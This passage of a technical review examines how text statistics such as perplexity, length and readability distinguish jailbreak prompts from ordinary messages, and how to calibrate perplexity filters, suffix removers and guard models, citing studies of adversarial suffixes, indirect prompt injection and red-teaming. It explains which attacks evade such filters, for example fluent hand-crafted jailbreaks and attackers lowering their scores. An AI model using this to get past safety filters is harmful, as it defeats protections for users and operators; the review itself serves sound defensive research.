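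Matching conversations by length, however, can remove some of the attacker's effort from the comparison, because writing a long scenario may be part of that effort. Matching can also change which attacks remain in the sample. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the conversations with at least six turns, the share of successful attacks dropped from 69.6% to 21.9%, because this excluded most of the quick successes. They recommend reporting results with and without the correction for length, and the difference shows how much length contributes.

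Researchers should account for copied templates before comparing jailbreaks with ordinary conversations. If 30% of the jailbreak prompts are copies of one template that is longer than 98% of ordinary messages, those copies alone would add about 0.29 to delta, although they represent one author's work. *Do Anything Now* grouped its jailbreaks by how many single-character edits it takes to turn one into another, and found 131 groups of related prompts. Researchers can keep one prompt from each group, or give every group the same total weight. They should also calculate margins of error by resampling whole groups, since a hundred variants of one template contain much less information than a hundred separate prompts.

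The results should include a delta and its margin of error for every metric within each type of attack, without averaging positive and negative values. The share of jailbreaks that score above 99% of ordinary messages would also be useful. If that share is well above 1%, the group contains some unusual attacks, even when delta is close to zero.

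## Setting a threshold to detect attacks

Typical jailbreaks have scores too similar to those of ordinary messages for reliable detection, but unreadable suffixes have such high perplexity that a simple filter can catch them. A developer building this filter has to choose a score, set a threshold, measure which attacks stay below it, and decide what to do with messages above it.

### Choosing a score

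The score has to suit the attack. Perplexity suits optimised suffixes. For enciphered or encoded text, *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes the average number of characters per token. This average is low for such text because tokenizers split unusual text into many short pieces. Calculating it doesn't require a language model, so it takes much less compute than perplexity.

Researchers often compare scores by AUC. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) report the AUC of perplexity with six open chat models. It was 0.70 to 0.82 for attacks by AutoDAN, a program that generates fairly readable jailbreaks, and 0.49 to 0.53, about the same as guessing, for a group of hand-crafted ones.

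Even an AUC of 0.82 is less useful than it sounds, because AUC covers all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all ordinary messages. If the scores of attacks and ordinary messages follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 means that a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary messages would catch about 15% of attacks, and one that flags 0.1% would catch about 4%. The highest AUC in Creo and colleagues' comparison was 0.60, for length. Under the same assumption, a threshold on length that flags 1% of ordinary messages would catch 2% to 3% of attacks. Real scores rarely follow such curves, so studies of detectors should report the share of attacks caught at a stated false positive rate.

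### An early test with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with optimised suffixes, 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them were above 200, except some that still had the search program's starting text of exclamation marks. Alon and Kamfonas did not count these exceptions as real attacks.

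They rated detectors by the F2 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Writing precision and recall as counts of messages gives an equivalent formula:

F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false flags)

A missed attack therefore counts four times as much as a false positive. Alon and Kamfonas chose this weighting because they considered it worse to miss an attack than to reject a harmless message.

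The best single perplexity threshold was 997, or about 1,000. The researchers also trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, suffix attacks only | Suffix attacks missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | Almost none | About 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | About 25 | About 50 |
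| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 4 | 1 |

The test set had 359 suffix attacks, 23 human-written jailbreaks and roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas report that the combined classifier caught 355 of the suffix attacks and missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. The other counts in the last two columns are estimates, found by solving the F2 formula for the numbers that fit both scores. These estimates are based on the assumption that the simple thresholds also missed every human-written jailbreak, which is likely given the low perplexity of those prompts.

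With perplexity alone, a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary prompts. Measuring prompt length as well largely removes this trade-off, because length separates the suffix attacks from the very short ordinary prompts that also have high perplexity.

One false flag in 26,000 is probably too optimistic for a live service. The ordinary test prompts came from the same seven datasets as the training prompts, and two thirds of them came from a single collection of instructions. The suffixes also all came from one search program and the same starting text, so the classifier may have learned the typical length of these particular attacks. Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to real use would be better.

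The F2 score also depends on how common attacks are in the test set. If the test set had contained a tenth as many suffix attacks, the threshold of 400 would have had an F2 of about 42% instead of 87%, even though the classification of each message would not have changed. F2 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of attacks.

### Calibrating the threshold on ordinary messages

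Jain and colleagues set their threshold using plainly worded harmful requests rather than ordinary messages. The filter caught every suffix attack with four of the five models they tested, and 99% with the fifth. Windowed perplexity caught every attack with all five models.

Jain and colleagues then ran both filters on ordinary instructions. Whole-text perplexity flagged 6.3% of them on average, and windowed perplexity flagged 8.9%, with a range from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. They conclude that rejecting about one in ten harmless requests would be untenable.

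Part of the problem is how they chose the threshold. The perplexity of short, tidy harmful requests says little about how high an ordinary message with code or spelling mistakes can score. A developer can instead decide how many false flags are acceptable and calculate the threshold from ordinary messages:

1. Take a random sample of messages from the service that will use the filter, for example 100,000.
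2. Score the messages and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, set the threshold just below the 100th score.
4. Read the top 100 messages. If some are attacks, remove them and set the threshold again.
5. Check the false positive rate on messages from a later month.

The fourth step matters because attacks are concentrated at the top of the list. If one message in 1,000 were a suffix attack, attacks could fill the top 100 places. The threshold would then be higher than intended, and the filter would miss some attacks that the intended threshold would have caught.

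The sample has to be large because, in a small one, the estimate of a low false positive rate depends on a handful of flagged messages. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three newer detectors on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, the collection that Jain and colleagues used. Two of the detectors flagged one prompt each, a false positive rate of 0.12%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.7%, or from 30 to 6,900 false flags in a million messages. With 100 flags in 100,000 messages, the margin of error would be about a fifth of the estimate.

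An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of harmless messages without code but 9.1% of those with code, and a tenth of all harmless messages contain code. The overall false positive rate is 1%, but programmers would find the service hard to use. Code, very short messages and languages other than English tend to have high perplexity even when they are harmless, so developers should check the false positive rate for each group and may need separate thresholds.

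### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when a filter catches every attack, most of the messages it flags can be false positives. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 contain an optimised suffix. A filter that catches all 1,000 attacks but has the 6.3% false positive rate found by Jain and colleagues would also flag 62,937 of the 999,000 ordinary messages. Only 1,000 of its 63,937 flags, or about 1.6%, would be correct.

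The general formula is:

precision = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here, a is the share of messages that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. The table shows the formula's results for the same million messages, again assuming that the filter catches every attack.

| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
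| 8.9% | 88,911 | 1.1% |
| 6.3% | 62,937 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

When attacks are rare and the filter catches nearly all of them, its false positive rate must be about as low as the share of prompts that are attacks for half of its flags to be correct. In this example that share is 0.1%, so the 1% rate that many studies use as a standard setting is ten times too high.

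The share of a filter's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their detector on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were suffix attacks. At that rate, 41% of the flags from a filter with a 6.3% false positive rate would be correct. They chose 4.2% to match the share of toxic and unsafe messages in large chat logs. But most toxic messages contain no optimised suffix, so suffix attacks probably make up a much smaller share of the prompts sent to a public chatbot.

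### Measuring misses by type of attack

The overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas's combined classifier caught 355 of 382 attacks (93%), including 99% of the suffix attacks but none of the 23 human-written ones. Because that sample is so small, the true detection rate for human-written attacks could still be as high as about 15%.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a similar divide. The attacks were instructions hidden in emails, not jailbreaks by a user, but the perplexity filter works the same way. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless emails.

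| Type of attack | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable strings | 75% | 68.75% |
| Readable text, from two different methods | 0% | 0% |

The figures for unreadable strings are probably based on very few attacks. A rate of 68.75%, for example, is exactly 11 out of 16, and with a sample of that size the true rate could be from about 41% to 89%. The rates of zero for readable text fit the other studies.

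The researchers got their best results with windows of 20 tokens, which caught 90.5% of the unreadable strings at the same false positive rate. But in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's tests, 20 tokens was always the worst length. Developers therefore need to test several window lengths on their own data rather than take one from a published study.

A filter that flags high scores can also fail because attacks score lower than ordinary messages. Chen and colleagues tested a group of attacks that use material the safety training did not cover, such as ciphers. For one of these attacks, the AUC of perplexity was below 0.03 on two models. Almost every prompt that used this attack had a lower perplexity than almost every ordinary message, so the filter would have to flag nearly all ordinary messages to catch any of the attack prompts.

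*Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), the most recent comparison that includes a perplexity filter, tested six defences on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. The perplexity filter flagged none of its 3,000 test records, including 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded. These records reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be. The filter's true detection rate could still be as high as about 4%.

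The other defences did little better against single messages. Without any defence, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded, and the most effective defence reduced this to 10.7%. The choice of model made a much larger difference, since four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence. The study did not generally measure how often the defences flagged harmless messages.

All of these detection rates may be too high for future attacks, because attackers who know of a filter can lower their scores.

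### Locating the suspicious part of a message

A score for the whole message does not show which part is unusual. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes two algorithms that evaluate each token using its own probability and the neighbouring tokens. A heatmap of the results can show a reviewer where the suspicious string is.

A token's neighbours matter because ordinary text contains many isolated rare words. A simplified rule could score each way of labelling the tokens as ordinary or as part of an attack. Labelling a token as ordinary adds its surprisal to the score, labelling it as part of an attack adds 7, and each change of label from one token to the next adds 5. The program chooses the labels with the lowest total score.

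In the worked example for perplexity, "aerate" had a surprisal of 7.60 in the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil." Labelling it as an attack would lower the total penalty by 0.60 but add 10 for two changes of label, so the program labels it as ordinary. In a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, the mean surprisal is 9.21. Labelling the suffix as an attack lowers the penalty by 2.21 per token, or 44 in total, and adds one change of label because the suffix is at the end of the message. The program therefore marks the whole suffix as an attack.

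Alshaalan and Rodrigues locate suffixes with their running total of entropy, using the typical entropy of the chatbot's system prompt as the baseline. When the running total for the user's message exceeds a threshold, the detector reports the last point where the total was zero as the likely start of the suffix.

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, 80% of this detector's alarms came from inside a suffix and the rest from ordinary prompts. With windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% came from inside a suffix, depending on window length. Many of the other alarms came from windows that started in the request and ended in the suffix. These figures are for the smaller Llama 2 model.

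A program that has located a suffix can delete it. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses one small model to split a message into segments of about a sentence and another to classify each segment. The classifier was trained on ordinary instructions combined with machine-generated suffixes from a collection of more than 400,000. The program removes the suspicious segments and passes the rest to the chatbot. If the remaining text is a plainly worded harmful request, the chatbot's safety training should lead it to refuse.

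They counted an attack as successful if any of 20 suffixes worked.

| Target model | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2, newer attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The filter completely removed 76.4% of the suffixes and deleted the entire message in 2.9% of cases. Khachaturov and Mullins say it may not detect hand-crafted attacks, which have no separate suffix to remove.

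The classifier's F1 score, which is like F2 but weights missed attacks and false flags equally, was 98.4%. This score is a poor guide to everyday use because every prompt in that test had a suffix. To check the effect on harmless text, Khachaturov and Mullins ran standard language and reasoning tests with and without the filter. The models' results changed by between −5.1% and +0.8%. The larger losses suggest the filter sometimes removed text the model needed.

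### Classifiers that combine linguistic features

A classifier can use judgements about meaning instead of text statistics. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, for a platform on which medical students interview simulated patients. Six people rated each of 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how much it distracted from the task. The researchers trained small language models to predict the average ratings, and classifiers to detect jailbreaks from the four predictions.

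The final test used 281 held-out messages from 11 conversations. The most accurate classifier caught 50 of the 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 other messages (74.6% precision and 82.0% recall). When it used human ratings instead of ratings predicted by models, it caught 55 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 14 other messages, so some of the errors came from the predicted ratings.

The false positive rate was 7.7%, higher than the average for Jain and colleagues' whole-text filter. Precision was still good because 22% of the test messages were jailbreaks. If only one message in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 1% of the flags would be correct.

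The reported AUC of 0.871 describes only one threshold. It equals the average of the share of jailbreaks caught (82.0%) and the share of other messages passed (92.3%), as happens when AUC is computed from the final yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores. In cross-validation on the training conversations, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.966.

Nguyen and colleagues define jailbreaks much more broadly than most researchers do, counting any attempt to steer the simulated patient towards unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour, including jokes. The classifier missed students who politely asked for the answer to the case, and it wrongly flagged unfinished sentences and friendly remarks such as "Good for you." The annotators also disagreed about casual messages, which limits how accurate any classifier trained on their labels can be.

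The method is possible because the platform has a single purpose. A message about car repairs is suspicious in an interview with a patient, but a general chatbot routinely receives such messages. Such features are therefore promising for specialised services, but they need to be replaced for each new service.

### What to do with flagged messages

The lower the precision, the milder the response to a flag should be. At a precision of 1.6%, blocking every flagged message would reject about 63 harmless messages for each attack. Having people review the 63,937 flags in the example would also take about 530 hours, at 30 seconds each.

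Deleting only the suspicious part of a message is less drastic than blocking the whole message, but it can cause errors that are hard to notice. If a filter removes an error log from a programmer's question, the chatbot answers a question the programmer didn't ask. Khachaturov and Mullins's program can raise a warning instead of deleting text, so the service can log the message or ask the user to rephrase it.

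Jain and colleagues suggest applying other defences to flagged messages, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. In one defence they tested, another language model paraphrases the message, which tends to destroy an unreadable suffix. Paraphrasing can also worsen answers to harmless messages, so they recommend it mainly for messages a detector has already flagged.

Another option is a guard model, a language model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested Meta's Llama Guard on their stream of 17,297 prompts. The first version caught 85% of the attacks with a precision of 77%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. It took 0.55 seconds per prompt, so checking a million messages would take 153 hours of computing time, while checking only the 63,937 flagged ones would take about 10 hours.

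Combining two detectors in this way can also greatly reduce false flags. Suppose a perplexity filter catches 95% of suffix attacks and flags 1% of ordinary messages, and the guard model then checks the flagged ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the combination will catch 81% of the attacks and flag about 0.01% of ordinary messages. In the example with a million messages, 88% of the final flags would be correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because both detectors may well flag the same strange but harmless message.

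The disadvantage is that the guard model never sees the messages that the first filter lets through. A service that used perplexity to choose which messages to check would send hardly any human-written jailbreaks to the guard model, even if the guard model could recognise them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that their entropy detector could avoid 42% of the calls to Llama Guard with no real loss of accuracy, compared with 18% for windowed perplexity. But all the attacks in their stream had optimised suffixes. For a public chatbot, it is safer to have a guard model check every message and to use perplexity as an additional test for suffixes.

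Guard models also tend to flag fewer ordinary messages than perplexity filters do. In the tests for *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard flagged 1.4% of the AlpacaEval prompts, while Jain and colleagues found that a perplexity filter flagged 6.3%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0.1% to 2.2% for four current systems on another set of harmless prompts. However, *HE-Guardrail* attributes the lowest false positive rates in its comparison to more permissive rules that also let more attacks through, so a low rate alone doesn't make a detector good.

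Detectors can wrongly flag a far higher share of harmless messages when those messages resemble attacks. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested detectors on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, and every specialised jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of them on average. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. General-purpose language models had higher median detection rates on three of the four jailbreak datasets. *BELLS-O* concludes that the specialised detectors respond to the form of a jailbreak rather than to harmful intent. Developers whose users write a lot of role-play should therefore include harmless role-play prompts when they calibrate any detector.

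## Checking whether the scores measure sophistication

A researcher who wants to show that jailbreaks are becoming more sophisticated needs a score that measures sophistication, while a detector only has to separate attacks from ordinary messages. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers cannot directly verify qualities such as personality.

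*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts tests of this kind with rulers and scales. A token count is like a ruler because it measures length directly. Sophistication has no unit to count, so the evidence that a score tracks it has to be indirect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common measurement failures. In construct underrepresentation, a measure covers only part of the quality it is meant to capture, as when a text score misses a clever idea in plain words. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to that quality, such as a typing error, changes the score. Researchers can look for both by making edits that don't affect a prompt's sophistication, comparing scores for prompts by authors of different skill, and checking the scores against an independent judgement.

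### Edits that should not change the score

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of three short film reviews. The last column is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

| Text | Perplexity | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 | 4.92 |
| This film is bad | 237 | 5.47 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 | 6.95 |

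Replacing "good" with "bad" in the review reverses its meaning but less than doubles its perplexity, while adding an extra "d" preserves the meaning and multiplies the perplexity by more than seven. Abad Rocamora and colleagues warn against using perplexity to judge whether a change to a text is noticeable. Perplexity also fails to measure sophistication here, because all three versions of the review took the same skill to write.

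The example exaggerates the problem because the text is so short. If the extra "d" is one additional token, it adds 13 to 15 nats of surprisal. In a 100-token message with a perplexity of 30, the same error would raise the perplexity only to about 33. But differences between groups of messages can also be small. Creo and colleagues found a negligible difference in surprisal between jailbreaks and ordinary messages, which could arise just because one group contains more typing errors.

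Punctuation also affects perplexity. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) scored passages from well-written Wikipedia articles with a large version of GPT-2. Removing the last punctuation mark of each passage raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. These averages may depend heavily on a few extreme passages, since the standard deviation of the original scores was about 1,000.

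Their results for repetition are more convincing. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, perplexity rose for only 2.4% of the passages, and the average fell from 412 to 36. Newer scoring models have the same weakness. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that highly repetitive text could have a low perplexity under Llama 3.1 despite being incoherent.

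Even splitting a message in two can change its score. Wang and colleagues scored two consecutive sentences about the Roman emperor Nero separately and got perplexities of 77 and 188. When they scored the sentences together, the perplexity fell to 61, because the first sentence helps the model predict the second.

Translation is another useful edit. "Ez a film jó" is Hungarian for "This film is good", and a Hungarian speaker needs no extra skill to write it. The table shows the expected effect of four edits on the scores, assuming the software ignores punctuation when it counts words.

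| Edit | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Compression ratio | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typing error in a long message | Rises slightly | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| No punctuation | Rises | Unchanged | Changes slightly | Rises sharply |
| Translation from English | Usually rises | Depends on word endings | Depends on the script | Becomes meaningless |
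| Whole text pasted twice | Falls | Halves | Falls by up to half | Unchanged |

Each score fails at least one of these tests. How much a failure matters depends on the difference the researcher wants to explain. If removing the full stops changes a score by as much as the gap between attacks and ordinary messages, the researcher has to check whether the two groups are punctuated differently.

Editing a prompt is a fair test of a score only if the edit doesn't change how much skill the prompt shows. Some attackers deliberately use an unusual language or spelling as part of their method, so editing these features could change that too. Ordinary messages are safer to test on, because unusual language or spelling in them is usually incidental.

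### Groups that should score differently

A score that gave every message a 5 would pass all the tests above, so a valid score must also change when sophistication does. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores of jailbreaks by novices and experienced red-teamers, or of first drafts and later versions by the same person. No published study appears to have made such a comparison.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes close to checking this. Its 92 participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. The study counted the 46 who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 1 to 5 out of 10 as novices, and the 46 who rated it at 6 to 10 as experts. The experts tended to get more detailed answers and to succeed more often. Most novices (39) tried asking for the story directly, compared with 11 experts.

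The study compared success and strategy but not text scores. The researchers recorded every prompt with a time stamp, so their data could be used to compare scores between groups and between drafts. With one score for each participant, the 95% margin of error for a Cliff's delta near zero would be about ±0.24, so only a fairly large difference between groups would be detectable.

Self-rated skill is also a weak basis for grouping participants. *Don't Listen To Me* acknowledges that the ratings may be biased and that few participants rated themselves 8 or higher. Some participants had ChatGPT write or reword parts of their prompts, so a text score would partly measure the model's wording rather than their own.

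Another possible source is the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a defence against jailbreaks. Applicants described themselves as new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist red-teamers, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by finding security flaws. These categories are still self-reported, but a person's occupation is easier to verify than a rating out of ten.

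Creo and colleagues found that specialised communities and the general public score alike, which would count against the scores as measures of sophistication if the specialists' prompts were more skilled. But most of the specialists' conversations that they inspected were not jailbreak attempts, so the two groups may have differed little in skill.

Experienced users write ordinary prompts differently from newer users. Anthropic (2026) had its Claude model estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts. The estimate rose by almost one year for each additional year since the user had signed up. Although this estimate is a model's rating and not one of the four families of scores, the result shows that comparing known groups can reveal differences in how they write.

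Skill is only one possible reason for the rise. Anthropic points out that early users may already have been programmers when they joined, and that the data leaves out people who gave up on Claude. Task choice also matters. Users who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. In Anthropic's previous data, requests about personal life averaged 9.1 years of schooling and software requests 13.8. Replacing six personal requests in every hundred with software requests would raise the average by about 0.3 years, even if nobody's writing changed.

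Comparing drafts by the same author avoids many of these problems because the language and goal also stay the same. Researchers should state in advance whether they expect the score to rise or fall. Later drafts may be longer because the author added detail, or shorter because the author found a simpler approach. Without a prediction, researchers could interpret almost any difference as a sign of skill.

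### Agreement with an independent judgement

Human ratings are the most direct check on the scores, but people often disagree about complexity. For *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, computer science students labelled 120 malicious requests as simple or complex, with three students per request. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.26, far below the 0.925 that raters reached when identifying jailbreaks for *Do Anything Now*. After two more students labelled the 52 requests on which the first three had disagreed, the majority label was "complex" for 76.7% of the 120 requests.

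The low kappa partly reflects this imbalance. If the three students were unanimous on the other 68 requests, any two of them agreed about 71% of the time, and the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is about 61%. Gwet's AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement, was 0.53.

The instructions also told the students to think like a non-expert when judging complexity, which is hard for computer science students judging a question about cybersecurity. In about 16% of the labels, a student called a request complex but said they could have written a similar one.

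The researchers then looked for an automatic method that reproduced the majority labels. They tried about 1.5 million combinations of language models, instructions, readability formulas and thresholds. The best one combined GPT-4.1 with a Dale-Chall threshold of 9.9 and matched 107 of the 120 labels (89.17%). Labelling every request "complex" would have matched 92. The true improvement is probably smaller than this 15-label difference, because the researchers used the same 120 requests to choose the best combination and to measure its accuracy.

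This result only weakly supports using readability scores to measure sophistication. The accuracy is for a combination that includes Dale-Chall, so Dale-Chall itself may have contributed little. The labels also describe the request rather than the jailbreak.

Noise in the ratings limits how strongly any score can correlate with them. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from real differences between prompts. If the reliability is 0.5, even a perfect score would correlate with the ratings at only 0.71. Doubling the number of raters would raise the reliability to 0.67 and the limit to 0.82.

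Researchers could compare the text scores with the time spent writing each prompt, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the finished prompt. In the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants submitted their jailbreaks with self-reported development times. However, people may misremember their hours or count them differently. Time stamps would be more reliable, although they also include breaks.

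Time also depends on the target, as AISI's timed attacks showed. Davies reports that models with publicly available weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Times are comparable only between attacks on the same system with the same kind of request. Even then, they measure effort more than skill. An expert may write in 20 minutes what takes a novice three hours, so a score that tracks skill could fall as writing time rises.

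Having a model rate prompts against a written rubric is cheaper than having people do it, and makes it possible to rate a million prompts. Before using its schooling estimates, Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of conversations. It describes the estimates as directionally accurate but not exact. The estimates also correlated with the actual education of workers in the occupations the tasks belonged to.

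That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could give a legal question a high rating on the grounds that lawyers have long educations, even if the user worded it simply. A rubric for jailbreaks should therefore have separate scores for the request, the method of getting round the refusal, and the wording. People should check a sample of the scores, as with ratings of reading difficulty.

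A correlation with any of these criteria may come from something else that affects both measures, such as length. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends measuring several qualities, each in several ways, and comparing the results in a table. For example, people could rate 200 prompts for both sophistication and fluency, and the researcher could compute a text score for each quality. If the sophistication score correlated at 0.3 with the sophistication ratings but at 0.7 with the fluency ratings, it would mainly measure fluency.

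*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses "convergent evidence" for agreement between related measures and "discriminant evidence" for a lack of correlation between unrelated ones. Agreement among the text scores adds little evidence that they measure sophistication, since the type-token ratio and the compression ratio can agree just because both fall as a prompt gets longer.

### Whether to use the scores without this evidence

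There are good reasons to use text scores even though nobody has validated them for jailbreaks. They need few resources, and anyone who runs the same program on the same text gets the same result, whereas three students disagreed on 52 of 120 requests. The scores also describe the text correctly whether or not they reflect skill. Finding that jailbreaks have become longer or more repetitive would help someone design a filter.

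The main objection is that the scores depend on a prompt's wording, not the idea behind it. An attacker who invents a new pretext and one who rewords an old pretext can get identical scores, and a person who pastes in a famous prompt gets the same score as its author. Adding more of these scores does not solve the problem, because they also measure only wording.

The scores could still measure sophistication indirectly if more skilled attackers tend to word their prompts differently. Comparing prompts written by novices and experts would test this. Until someone does, a difference in scores is evidence only about wording, and similar scores do not show that jailbreaks take no more skill than ordinary messages.

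### What a study should report

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of research on chatbots built for particular tasks, found that few authors defined the quality they wanted to measure and hardly any gave evidence for their metrics. Readers of a jailbreak study need the following details to interpret its scores.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Meaning | What "complex" or "sophisticated" means in the study, and which way each score should move |
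| Labels | How the researchers identified jailbreaks and ordinary messages, and how often a manual check found errors |
| Texts | Sources, dates, languages and lengths; treatment of copies, code and encoded text; exclusions from each group |
| Perplexity | Exact scoring model and tokenizer, context, treatment of the first token, base of any logarithms, and window length |
| Lexical diversity | Rules for counting words, and the window or sample size |
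| Compression | Program and settings, direction of the ratio, and any correction for headers |
| Readability | Formula, software, and rules for ending a sentence |
| Differences | Effect size and margin of error for every score, within each dataset, with and without matching for length |
| Detection | Threshold, false positive rate on ordinary messages, and share of each type of attack caught |
| Validity | Effects of harmless edits, differences between groups of known skill, and agreement with an independent judgement |

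Researchers with nothing to report in the last row can still publish their scores, but they should name the scores after what they measure, such as "unpredictable wording" or "repetition", not "sophistication".
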